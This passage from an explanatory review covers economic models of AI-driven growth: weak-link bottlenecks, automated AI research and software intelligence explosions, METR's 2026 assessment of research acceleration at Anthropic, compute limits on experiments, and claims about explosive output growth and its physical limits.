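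People are the only weak links in the model, but Jones said on a podcast that land and natural resources could be too. If the model included them, the earlier limit on the share of fixed inputs would apply even after full automation.

### Replies to the weak-link view

Many people who expect faster growth accept that weak links exist but doubt that humans will remain the weak links for long. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply from an investment blog, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The author thinks AI that learns from one task to the next has broken the historical trend, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any supposedly difficult task the economy needs.

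This reply disputes the assumption that the past pace of automation predicts how quickly machines will take over tasks. The objection is reasonable, since a curve fitted to looms, tractors and spreadsheets cannot show when a general-purpose robot will arrive. But much of the post's evidence comes from tasks done on computers, particularly measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete. The post's forecast that physical work will follow the same trend rests on demonstrations of robot dexterity and the view that only ordinary engineering problems remain.

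AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* defends a similar claim without assuming any new technology. It argues that if AI can do cognitive work, building the machinery for it to do physical work is relatively straightforward. Manufacturers could then produce workers as well as tools for the first time.

Jones's examples instead suggest that AI changes the economy slowly. Self-driving cars were still spreading slowly more than 20 years after a celebrated 2005 desert race. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. Both examples involve systems built for one job, so they are weaker evidence about AI that can learn many jobs. Jones also told the podcast that he saw no reason why growth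 could not become significantly faster within 25 years.

Another objection is that σ may rise as firms reorganise production. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, so firms can only find better ways of doing each one. But a car maker could redesign the car to need hardly any hand-fitted wiring, and a builder could make houses in a factory where robots can reach every cable. These changes remove a weak link without requiring a machine that can do the old task.

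A modest rise in σ would matter a great deal. An approximate version of the formula for Φ is

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ yearly growth of output

If people improve by 0.5% a year, with automation of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, Φ is about 1 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. In the second case, growth accelerates without limit. But if ChatGPT overestimated automation by a factor of two, Φ is only about 0.6 at σ = 0.3, and long-run growth is below 2%. Firms have had decades to reorganise around computers, yet the share of income going to computers has fallen since 2000, so reorganisation has not yet made computing a good substitute for everything else.

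Automation might also overcome the weak links because inventors concentrate on them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that a single stock of ideas improves every task in Jones and Tonetti's model. In reality, whoever automates a bottleneck can make a fortune, so researchers are likely to work on the bottlenecks first. If wiring were a bottleneck, for example, a hundred thousand copied engineers could all work on it.

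But employers have always had this incentive, since they gain most from automating expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti assume in their accounts that the tasks firms automate tend to have above-average labour costs. The past rate of 1.7% a year therefore already includes a good deal of deliberate effort. Coey's point would change the forecast much only if copied researchers solved these problems much faster than well-paid human engineers have. That is plausible when clever design can remove a bottleneck, but less so when removing it takes years of testing in people's homes.

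Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would drop the assumption that the workforce grows only with the human population. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already do tasks without human help, and society can already build more of them. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that require people in the model, so the objection depends on how soon machines will be able to do everything.

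Coey also suggests that AI might help scientists recombine earlier work and choose better projects, which would lower β and raise λ. It might make people better at the bottleneck tasks, too. In the model, a machine either replaces the worker on a task or does not help with that task at all. But if a robot held the cable while an electrician connected it, the electrician might wire twice as many buildings. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

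Investors appear to expect growth that is either between the two simulations or faster than both. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a study by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter in which they infer from technology companies' spending on data centres that output in 2030 would be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher, depending on how large the AI sector becomes. They assume that companies keep building until another data centre would earn no profit. The range is too wide to be very informative, and it reflects what the companies believe, which could be wrong, as many railway investors were in the 1840s.

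A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, observed that forecasts that leave out a bottleneck can be too high or too low. If an economy removes one bottleneck, another may soon limit growth. But if a bottleneck that nobody modelled held back past growth, removing it could produce more growth than the historical record suggests.

### Automating research or automating work

Some authors at Epoch AI argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work broadly rather than from automating research. Only about 2% of American workers are researchers, so replacing them saves little directly. AI that could do most jobs would increase output immediately, without any new discoveries. It would also let society multiply its workforce, which makes growth accelerate in the earlier models when β is around 3.

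Jones and Tonetti's history partly supports this view, since almost all the productivity growth they measure depended on machines spreading to new tasks. But research improved those machines, which would otherwise have stayed too expensive to replace workers. Copied researchers might likewise contribute most by designing robot hands and cheaper batteries, and the benefit would appear in the statistics as automation in warehouses and on building sites.

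The timing of the gains also depends on which kind of automation comes first. Ten times as many researchers would eventually double the level of technology, but this would take many decades. Automating half of all labour would raise output by 19% to 48% in the calculation above, as soon as firms could reorganise. At a low σ, broad automation therefore produces the larger gain at first, but more research could produce the larger gain in the long run. If machines could do nearly everything, broad automation would produce the larger gain in both periods.

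### How long firms take to adopt new ideas

Even when a machine can do a task cheaply, many firms will not use it straight away. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) cited the farm tractor and the electric factory as examples of slow adoption, and quoted the economic historian Paul David, who called the switch to electric factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvement came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building, and owners often had to wait until the old factory wore out to do this. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

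A fixed delay in adopting new technology lowers output more when technology improves quickly. Suppose firms always use technology that is 15 years old. If technology improves by 1% a year, output is about 14% lower than it would be if everyone used the latest methods. If technology improves by 20% a year, output is about 94% lower. Such a large gap would give firms a strong incentive to catch up, so the delay would surely shrink. But any remaining delay would also postpone the income that pays for the next round of research.

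The spread of ideas between firms seems to have slowed. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, starts from Fort and colleagues' finding that something other than a shortage of ideas has weakened firms' growth. It cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who argue that ideas now pass more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest. This would explain why a few firms have come to dominate many industries, why profit margins have risen and why fewer new firms enter. Other research finds that the productivity gap between the leading firms and the rest has widened.

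Suppose a discovery raises productivity by 10% wherever firms use it. If only the leading firms adopt it, and they produce a fifth of all output, the economy gains 2%. A thousand more discoveries that only the leading firms adopted would mostly widen the gap between them and other firms, until the other firms copied the discoveries or customers switched to the leaders.

The evidence that slow diffusion is the main problem is indirect. Akcigit and Ates show that slow diffusion is consistent with rising concentration and falling entry, but other causes could explain parts of this pattern. Fatih Karahan and colleagues, for example, attribute much of the long decline in start-ups to slower growth of the labour force. Cheap copies might help start-ups overcome this, since a new company could staff itself without recruiting.

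Copies could also carry know-how between firms. Much of what a successful company knows never appears in a patent, and competitors usually learn it by hiring people who have worked there. An AI system that had installed the new catalyst in one plant could be copied to a thousand others the next day. The obstacle would then be ownership, because a chemical company that paid to train such a system would want to keep it from rivals. An AI supplier serving the whole industry might have to promise each customer not to pass on what it learned.

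Established companies can also use politics to protect themselves. EIG cites a study by Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti, who found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. The case against regulation in general is weaker. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal rules alone cannot explain why American business has become less dynamic.

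Rules could become more important once machines can do most work, because a law can require a person to do a task that no longer technically needs one. If a licensed electrician must inspect every new factory, the number of electricians limits how fast factories can multiply, however many robots are available to build them. A rule that requires a signature would slow growth much less than one that requires a day on site. Governments could relax such rules once the delays became obvious, though electricians might oppose this. Some rules would be worth keeping even if they slowed growth a lot, particularly since Jones expects weak links to delay AI's benefits more than its dangers.

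## When the copied researchers work on AI itself

Copied AI researchers might be able to increase their numbers sooner than copied chemists, who would have to wait for their discoveries to make money before anyone could afford more of them. If the AI researchers find a way to run themselves with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and if they find a better way to train AI systems, the next copies will also be more capable. AI progress could therefore accelerate well before the rest of the economy does.

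### A loop that needs no customers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the company running them has a fixed number of chips. Let A stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A doubles the number of copies the chips can run. The number of researchers is then proportional to A, and the ideas production function becomes

growth of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if β is below λ. The same condition applied in the economy-wide model when copies did only research, and it wasn't met because β for the whole economy is about 3.1. For software, β seems to be around 1, so progress may or may not accelerate.

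The results depend heavily on the exact value of β. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research. Cunningham and colleagues use that rate for recent progress. The lowest and highest β in the table span the earlier estimates for AI software.

| β for software | Change in the growth rate each time efficiency doubles | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
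|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | +15% | 3.4 years |
| 1 | None | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | −13% | 14 years |
| 2.7 | −69% | 67,000 years |

At β = 1, progress doesn't accelerate, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about six years. The table leaves out the jump in research when a huge number of copies first joins a few thousand human researchers, and it assumes that software can improve a thousandfold before reaching a limit.

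Researchers call acceleration with a fixed stock of chips a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development could create much more advanced ones within months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would put β between about 0.5 and 0.8 if λ is 1. As with the earlier estimates, larger experiments may explain some of the progress these figures are based on.

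### How AI differs from the Duplicator

The number of AI researchers depends on computing power, whereas anyone with enough money could use Karnofsky's Duplicator to make another scientist. A chip that runs a copy cannot at the same time train the next model, run an experiment or serve a paying customer. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't keep growing at that rate, because it can't exceed 100%.

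A duplicated scientist also keeps all the original's skills, whereas AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research did not necessarily speed up as much. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter considered a team that spends half its time coding and needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double the team's output, including code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the other work limits output less strictly, or that much of the new code adds little.

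Finally, copies from the Duplicator are never better than the original, but an AI company can replace all its AI researchers with a better model overnight. More researchers may not make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they couldn't, then doubling the number of copies and improving each copy are different kinds of progress, and measuring research effort with a single number hides the difference.

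### Four routes back to more AI labour

AI research can also speed itself up through the rest of the economy, by earning money for more chips or by making the chips better. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) combined these routes in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, growth accelerates if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human work that AI has taken over. The subscripts stand for producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Each kind of research has its own β, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

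The condition adds up the further growth in the AI workforce that results from a 1% increase, through four routes. More AI workers produce more output, which buys more chips. They improve software, so each chip runs more copies, and hardware, so each dollar buys more computing power. They also make discoveries in other fields, which raise output. Part of the extra output goes into equipment, which raises output again, and dividing by labour's share accounts for this. If the four routes together enlarge the AI workforce by more than another 1%, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

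With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, full automation of each kind of work contributes the following.

| Work that AI does completely | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 1 |
| Software research | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 1 ÷ 0.2 | 5 |
| Other research | 1 ÷ (0.6 × 3.1) | 0.54 |

Automating general research alone falls well short of the threshold, as in the earlier result for copies that only do research. Automating software research alone just reaches it, so growth would be steady at β_S = 1 and would accelerate if β_S were lower. Automating a fifth of hardware research alone would be enough. If AI did the same share of all four kinds of work, a little over 13% would be enough, since the four contributions add up to 7.54.

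Two thirds of that total comes from hardware. The β of 0.2 is the estimate for chip density, which is a poor guide to how much more computing power a dollar will buy in future. With β_H = 1, AI would need to do about 28% of all work instead of 13%. If AI contributed nothing to hardware research, it would need to do about 39% of the rest.

The hardware route is also slow. A better chip design is useless until a factory makes the chip, and new manufacturing methods can take decades to develop. The condition shows whether growth would eventually accelerate but doesn't account for how long each route takes, so an economy could meet it and see little change for years.

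The 13% figure also depends on how well AI's work can substitute for human work. The formula keeps each f constant as AI workers multiply, which corresponds to σ = 1. If σ is below 1, the work that AI has not taken over limits progress, and each further copy adds less. AI would then have to keep taking over new tasks for growth to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues study how fast that must happen, using a version of their model that divides research into separate tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

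### Measuring the loop

Instead of asking how much of AI research is automated, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more staff or computing power from outside, multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better software on AI > 1

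The return to research is λ/β. If progress has been fairly steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the quality of AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Past models gained about 4.5 points each time the computing power used for training doubled, and the team assumes that doubling the efficiency of the software has the same effect.

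With a return of 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress at the same pace. A doubling adds about 4.5 points, so the threshold is about 15% more research effort per point, and anything above that makes progress accelerate. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the newer model would have to make the company's research 15% more productive than the older one did.

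Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly ten- to twelvefold gain over the whole period.

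Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only part of what research needs. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the score and the productivity gain don't quite match. These problems mostly suggest the true figure is below 9%.

But 9% is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If each point added 3% to research effort at the start of the period and 15% by the end, the average would still be 9%, but Anthropic would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that self-sustaining acceleration could come soon.

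The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. If research effort still tripled each year, the slowest of the earlier estimates of software progress (1.5-fold a year) would raise the threshold to about 42% a point. The fastest (tenfold) would lower it to about 7%. That is below 9%, so the same survey would imply that acceleration was already self-sustaining. But if AI's own work now makes total research effort grow much more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher.

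Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest trials that give some teams more staff and others more computing power, or a cheaper survey asking managers how much each would help.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could get better at improving AI without becoming equally useful elsewhere, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. To keep improving itself, AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and many of these involve tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. A broad acceleration would also cover work whose quality is harder to judge, including most of what people are paid to do.

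AI's successes in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, fit a narrow acceleration well. Such an acceleration could produce many new theorems and very efficient software while hospitals and building sites changed slowly. Narrow progress might still spread. For instance, a system built to do well on tests might discover a method that lets AI learn from a few examples on the job, which would help with almost any kind of work.

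Acceleration could also be brief. Some parts of AI training have little room for improvement. If the programs that run calculations on a company's chips already use half of the chips' capacity, better programs can at most double the speed. A process that AI cannot improve could also limit the overall pace. AI companies may therefore go through growth spurts that look like the start of an explosion and then end.

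Data could also limit progress. Some researchers argue that most gains attributed to better algorithms came from better training data. Filtering out bad text helps only once, but AI systems may be able to create new exercises for training their successors.

### Anthropic in 2026

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. It looked at internal test results, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

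According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and the central figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

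If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. With λ = 1, that corresponds to about 1.8 times as much effective research effort, far less than the fourfold gain in the engineers' survey. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' suspicion that the engineers overestimated their gains, or at least that faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion.

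The doubling of Anthropic's pace could be a large one-time gain from AI coding agents, after which progress continued at the new speed. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each better model adds enough to research to make the next improvement come faster with the same staff and chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but this doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

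Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It says much of the evidence it saw was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has greatly accelerated progress. The company's August 2026 risk report assessed the dangers of automated research by the models it had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

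On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to expected as well as observed acceleration. The statement is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. It shows that Anthropic, which knows more about its unreleased models than anyone else does, expects a large acceleration.

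### Whether experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. A million copied researchers would have many more ideas, but without more chips they would have no additional computing power to test them.

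How much this matters depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. In the earlier laboratory example, where σ was 0.5, unlimited thinking only doubled research effort. It would multiply research effort by about 5 at σ = 0.7 and by about 500 at σ = 0.9, so a company's research might accelerate enormously before reaching the limit.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They reasoned that when computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company will buy more of it per researcher, and that the size of this increase shows how easily each can replace the other. They collected 27 observations of staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

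The basic model gives σ = 2.58, meaning that thinking easily replaces computing power. The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, which have grown enormously. Each experiment has therefore become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. Companies have paid for these experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The alternative gives σ = −0.10, a negative value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be worthless without extra experiments.

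Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, in every year. In the alternative model, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, although the model is supposed to explain that number. They acknowledge that the one-third estimate could be badly wrong.

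The choice between the models still matters because the condition for a software explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, β need only be below λ. If σ equals 1, β must be below λ times the share of research costs that goes to thinking. With λ = 1 and a share of one third, β would have to be below about 0.33, and few estimates are that low. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas would become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

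Epoch AI had argued that σ is often below 1 elsewhere in the economy and that this is evidence about AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds that estimates from manufacturing are only weak evidence, because an AI researcher can often design an experiment that uses a tenth of the computing power, while a factory worker cannot redesign a machine to use a tenth of the steel.

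Researchers can often learn from small experiments too. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. But if the company uses the computing it saves to train a more advanced model, experiments near the size of that model will need as much computing as before.

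Some improvements also work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency for the basic stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold a year for small models. If companies stopped adding chips, their researchers might keep finding better methods but lack the computing power to use them. But companies may have looked for such methods because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number, they would have reason to look for methods that work at their current scale.

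### Companies with slower or faster researchers

With so little data, some people use thought experiments. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) compare imaginary AI companies that have the same total computing power but differ in how many researchers they have and how much time those researchers get. In the made-up figures below, each company has the equivalent of a million chips for a year.

| Company | Researchers | Working time | Chips |
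|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2,000 | 1 week | 52 million |
| Normal | 2,000 | 1 year | 1 million |
| Fast | 2,000 | 52 years | About 19,000 |

The fast company represents AI researchers who think 52 times as quickly as people. In one calendar year they have 52 years' worth of thinking time to plan experiments and study results, but their chips seem 52 times slower to them.

Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little, because its staff could start a few huge experiments on Monday but would have hardly any time to learn from one result before designing the next test. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect the fast company to progress much faster than the normal one. Otherwise, today's companies would have to be at a special point where having less time to think would greatly slow their progress but having more would barely speed it up.

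The comparison is useful because it makes people think about how researchers spend their time. But the inference from the slow company to the fast one assumes that σ isn't low. If thinking and experiments matter equally and σ is 0.5, the slow company does about 4% as much research as the normal one, while the fast company does less than twice as much. At σ = 1, the slow company does 14% as much and the fast one does about seven times as much. The slow company does badly in both cases, so we can't infer from its failure which value of σ is right.

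Companies also have a reason to be near such a point, because they choose how much to spend on staff and on chips. A company with plenty of idle chips will hire more researchers. If the two inputs work well only in a certain proportion, sensible managers will end up close to it. Their researchers could then be productive today and still gain little from extra thinking time.

In a second thought experiment, which supports the other side, an AI company has today's staff but an abacus instead of chips. An economist who fitted the low-σ formula to the company's spending might conclude that even unlimited computing power would make progress only a few times faster. That would clearly be wrong, since modern AI would be impossible without computers. The computing available for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold since 2012, far more than the research workforce, and progress has not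 stalled for lack of people.

The abacus example shows that a single value of σ estimated around today's conditions is unlikely to hold over changes that large. How an acceleration would begin depends on σ over the next tenfold increase in thinking, and the example doesn't show that σ is high over that range.

Adding researchers is different from making them faster. A company with 104,000 researchers for one year has as many working hours as the fast company, but many of its staff would duplicate each other's work, and nobody could build on a result before it arrived. If λ = 0.5, multiplying the staff by 52 multiplies progress by only about seven, even with unlimited experiments. AI companies could run many copies at normal speed or fewer copies at high speed.

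### More copies and more capable copies

In Tadepalli's October 2026 model, a software explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the research tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Better efficiency works like population growth for AI researchers, but if some tasks still need people, those tasks eventually limit overall progress. Better capability removes these bottlenecks, but without better efficiency, a fixed number of copies must cover more tasks.

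Each kind of improvement has to keep up with research effort, which it does if the ratio of its growth rate to that of research effort is above 1. The number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and Tadepalli combines several estimates to conclude that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates (in logarithms) is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

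Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

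That ratio is uncertain because it relies on 96 test tasks being representative of AI research. METR chose tasks that people could complete under timed conditions, but real research includes projects that last months. If long tasks become rare at the slowest rate Tadepalli considers, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of runs, and only the efficiency ratio fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of runs. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

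The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, so it cannot settle the dispute over σ. If experiments seriously limit progress, an explosion is less likely than the model's results suggest.

### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat progress as continuous, but an AI company improves its AI in rounds. It develops a better method, uses it to train a new AI model, and puts that model to work on the next method. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines how explosive the process can be.

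Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example. Suppose AI systems design faster computers for themselves, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The faster systems need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years, they have gone through infinitely many doublings and their speed is infinite.

The result depends entirely on the rounds getting shorter. If each round took at least a week, only a finite number could fit into four years, and AI capability would remain finite however much it improved each time. Ord concludes that AI could progress towards infinity at a finite date only if the time per round fell towards zero quickly enough, and considers that very unlikely. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and building a chip factory takes years. A company can change the instructions around a model in seconds, but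 if the model itself stays the same, such changes will probably stop producing useful improvements.

Progress could still become extremely fast. If each round of research makes AI 30% better and takes people six months, AI would improve about 1.7-fold a year. If automation cut each round to one month, AI would improve about 23-fold a year. The growth rate would rise while the rounds were getting shorter, then level off once they could get no shorter. Later it would fall as AI approached the limits of its chips, training data or methods.

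Ord also warns that a measure of AI can rise sharply without AI's abilities becoming unlimited. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a system never made mistakes on the kinds of task tested. Such a system could still be worse than people at learning new skills, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

A few months of faster growth cannot show where the process will end. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the simplest models would predict infinity at a finite date, but if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, AI would never reach it. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

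## Consequences claimed for runaway scientific labour

People who write about copied researchers predict falling wages, sudden shifts in power, new weapons, cures for diseases and huge populations of digital people, as well as faster growth. Some of these predictions require explosive growth, but others require only faster research or cheap copies, so they could come true in an economy that still grew by 2% a year.

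| Claim | Who makes it | What it needs | Does it need explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every year or month | Karnofsky, Hanson | Copies and robots that can do nearly all work, including making more of themselves | Yes, by definition |
| A century of technological progress in a decade | MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI that replaces human researchers, and ways around slow experiments | No |
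| Wages fall towards the cost of running a copy | Hanson | Large numbers of copies that can do people's jobs | No |
| One country outgrows all the others | Shulman | A head start that rivals cannot make up | Yes |
| Governments cannot keep up | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Faster research, while people deliberate at the same speed as before | No |
| Harms arrive before benefits | Charles Jones | Essential tasks that AI can damage sooner than it can improve the rest | No |
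| Owners abuse copies | Karnofsky, Hanson | Copies that are persons but have no enforceable rights | No |

### How fast output could double

Karnofsky wrote that once people could be copied, an economy that used to double every few decades could double every year or month until it reached physical limits. He based this on the feedback loop between people and output, not on how long it takes to build machines.

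In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson derived even shorter doubling times from history. He estimated that growth became about 250 times as fast when farming replaced hunting, and about 60 times as fast when industry replaced farming. He concluded that another such jump would make the economy double in a week to a month. But world output now doubles every 15 years, and the same speed-ups would reduce that to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are also weak evidence for a forecast, especially when the data on ancient output are poor.

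Growth may be slower because factories take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. They imagine automated factories that can each build another in two years. If three quarters of them build new factories while the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. This growth of 32% a year is explosive but far slower than a doubling every month.

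They also calculate that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in less than six months. It would work five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year and cost about $25,000 a year to run. But robots could earn that much only while they were scarce. If competition cut the price of their work by 80%, each would earn $25,000 a year after running costs and take four years to pay for itself.

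MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, to support the possibility that industry could double in days or weeks. They don't confidently predict that it will grow that fast. The comparison is also imperfect because a self-copying factory would have to start with ore, while fruit flies start with fruit.

Energy would limit how long such growth could last. A tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth is roughly a thousand times the energy people use now, so energy use could double about ten times before reaching that level. If output needed as much energy per unit as it does today, an economy that doubled every month would get there within a year, and one that doubled every year would get there within a decade. According to the introduction to Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview, the hardest limit to engineer around would be waste heat, which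 would make Earth uninhabitable if machines produced more of it than the planet could radiate into space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system could supply and absorb about 2 billion times as much energy, which would allow some 31 further doublings if anyone could build machines there fast enough.

Materials could run short sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar power for a hundredfold increase in energy use would need about 20 billion tons of copper. Known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones together hold about 6.6 billion tons. The Earth's crust contains far more, but at concentrations too low to mine profitably today, so growth would depend on better mining or substitutes for copper.

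### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a claim about technology, which could advance quickly even if output did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the ideas production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. They assume that research effort normally grows by 4% a year, so technology grows by

0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year

A century at this rate makes technology about 3.5 times as good. Making the same progress in a decade requires technology to grow by 12.5% a year. With λ = 0.75, research effort must rise 21.5-fold to make growth ten times as fast. It must then keep growing by 40% a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Over ten years, that is another 29-fold increase, for a total of about 620-fold. If research effort grew steadily instead of jumping at the start, it would have to roughly double every year.

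MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow much faster once AI does as much research as people do. On the trends they cite, the number of AI researchers that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year. Even if growth were only fivefold a year, research effort would increase ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, this would make technology about 50 times as good, which would normally take more than 300 years.

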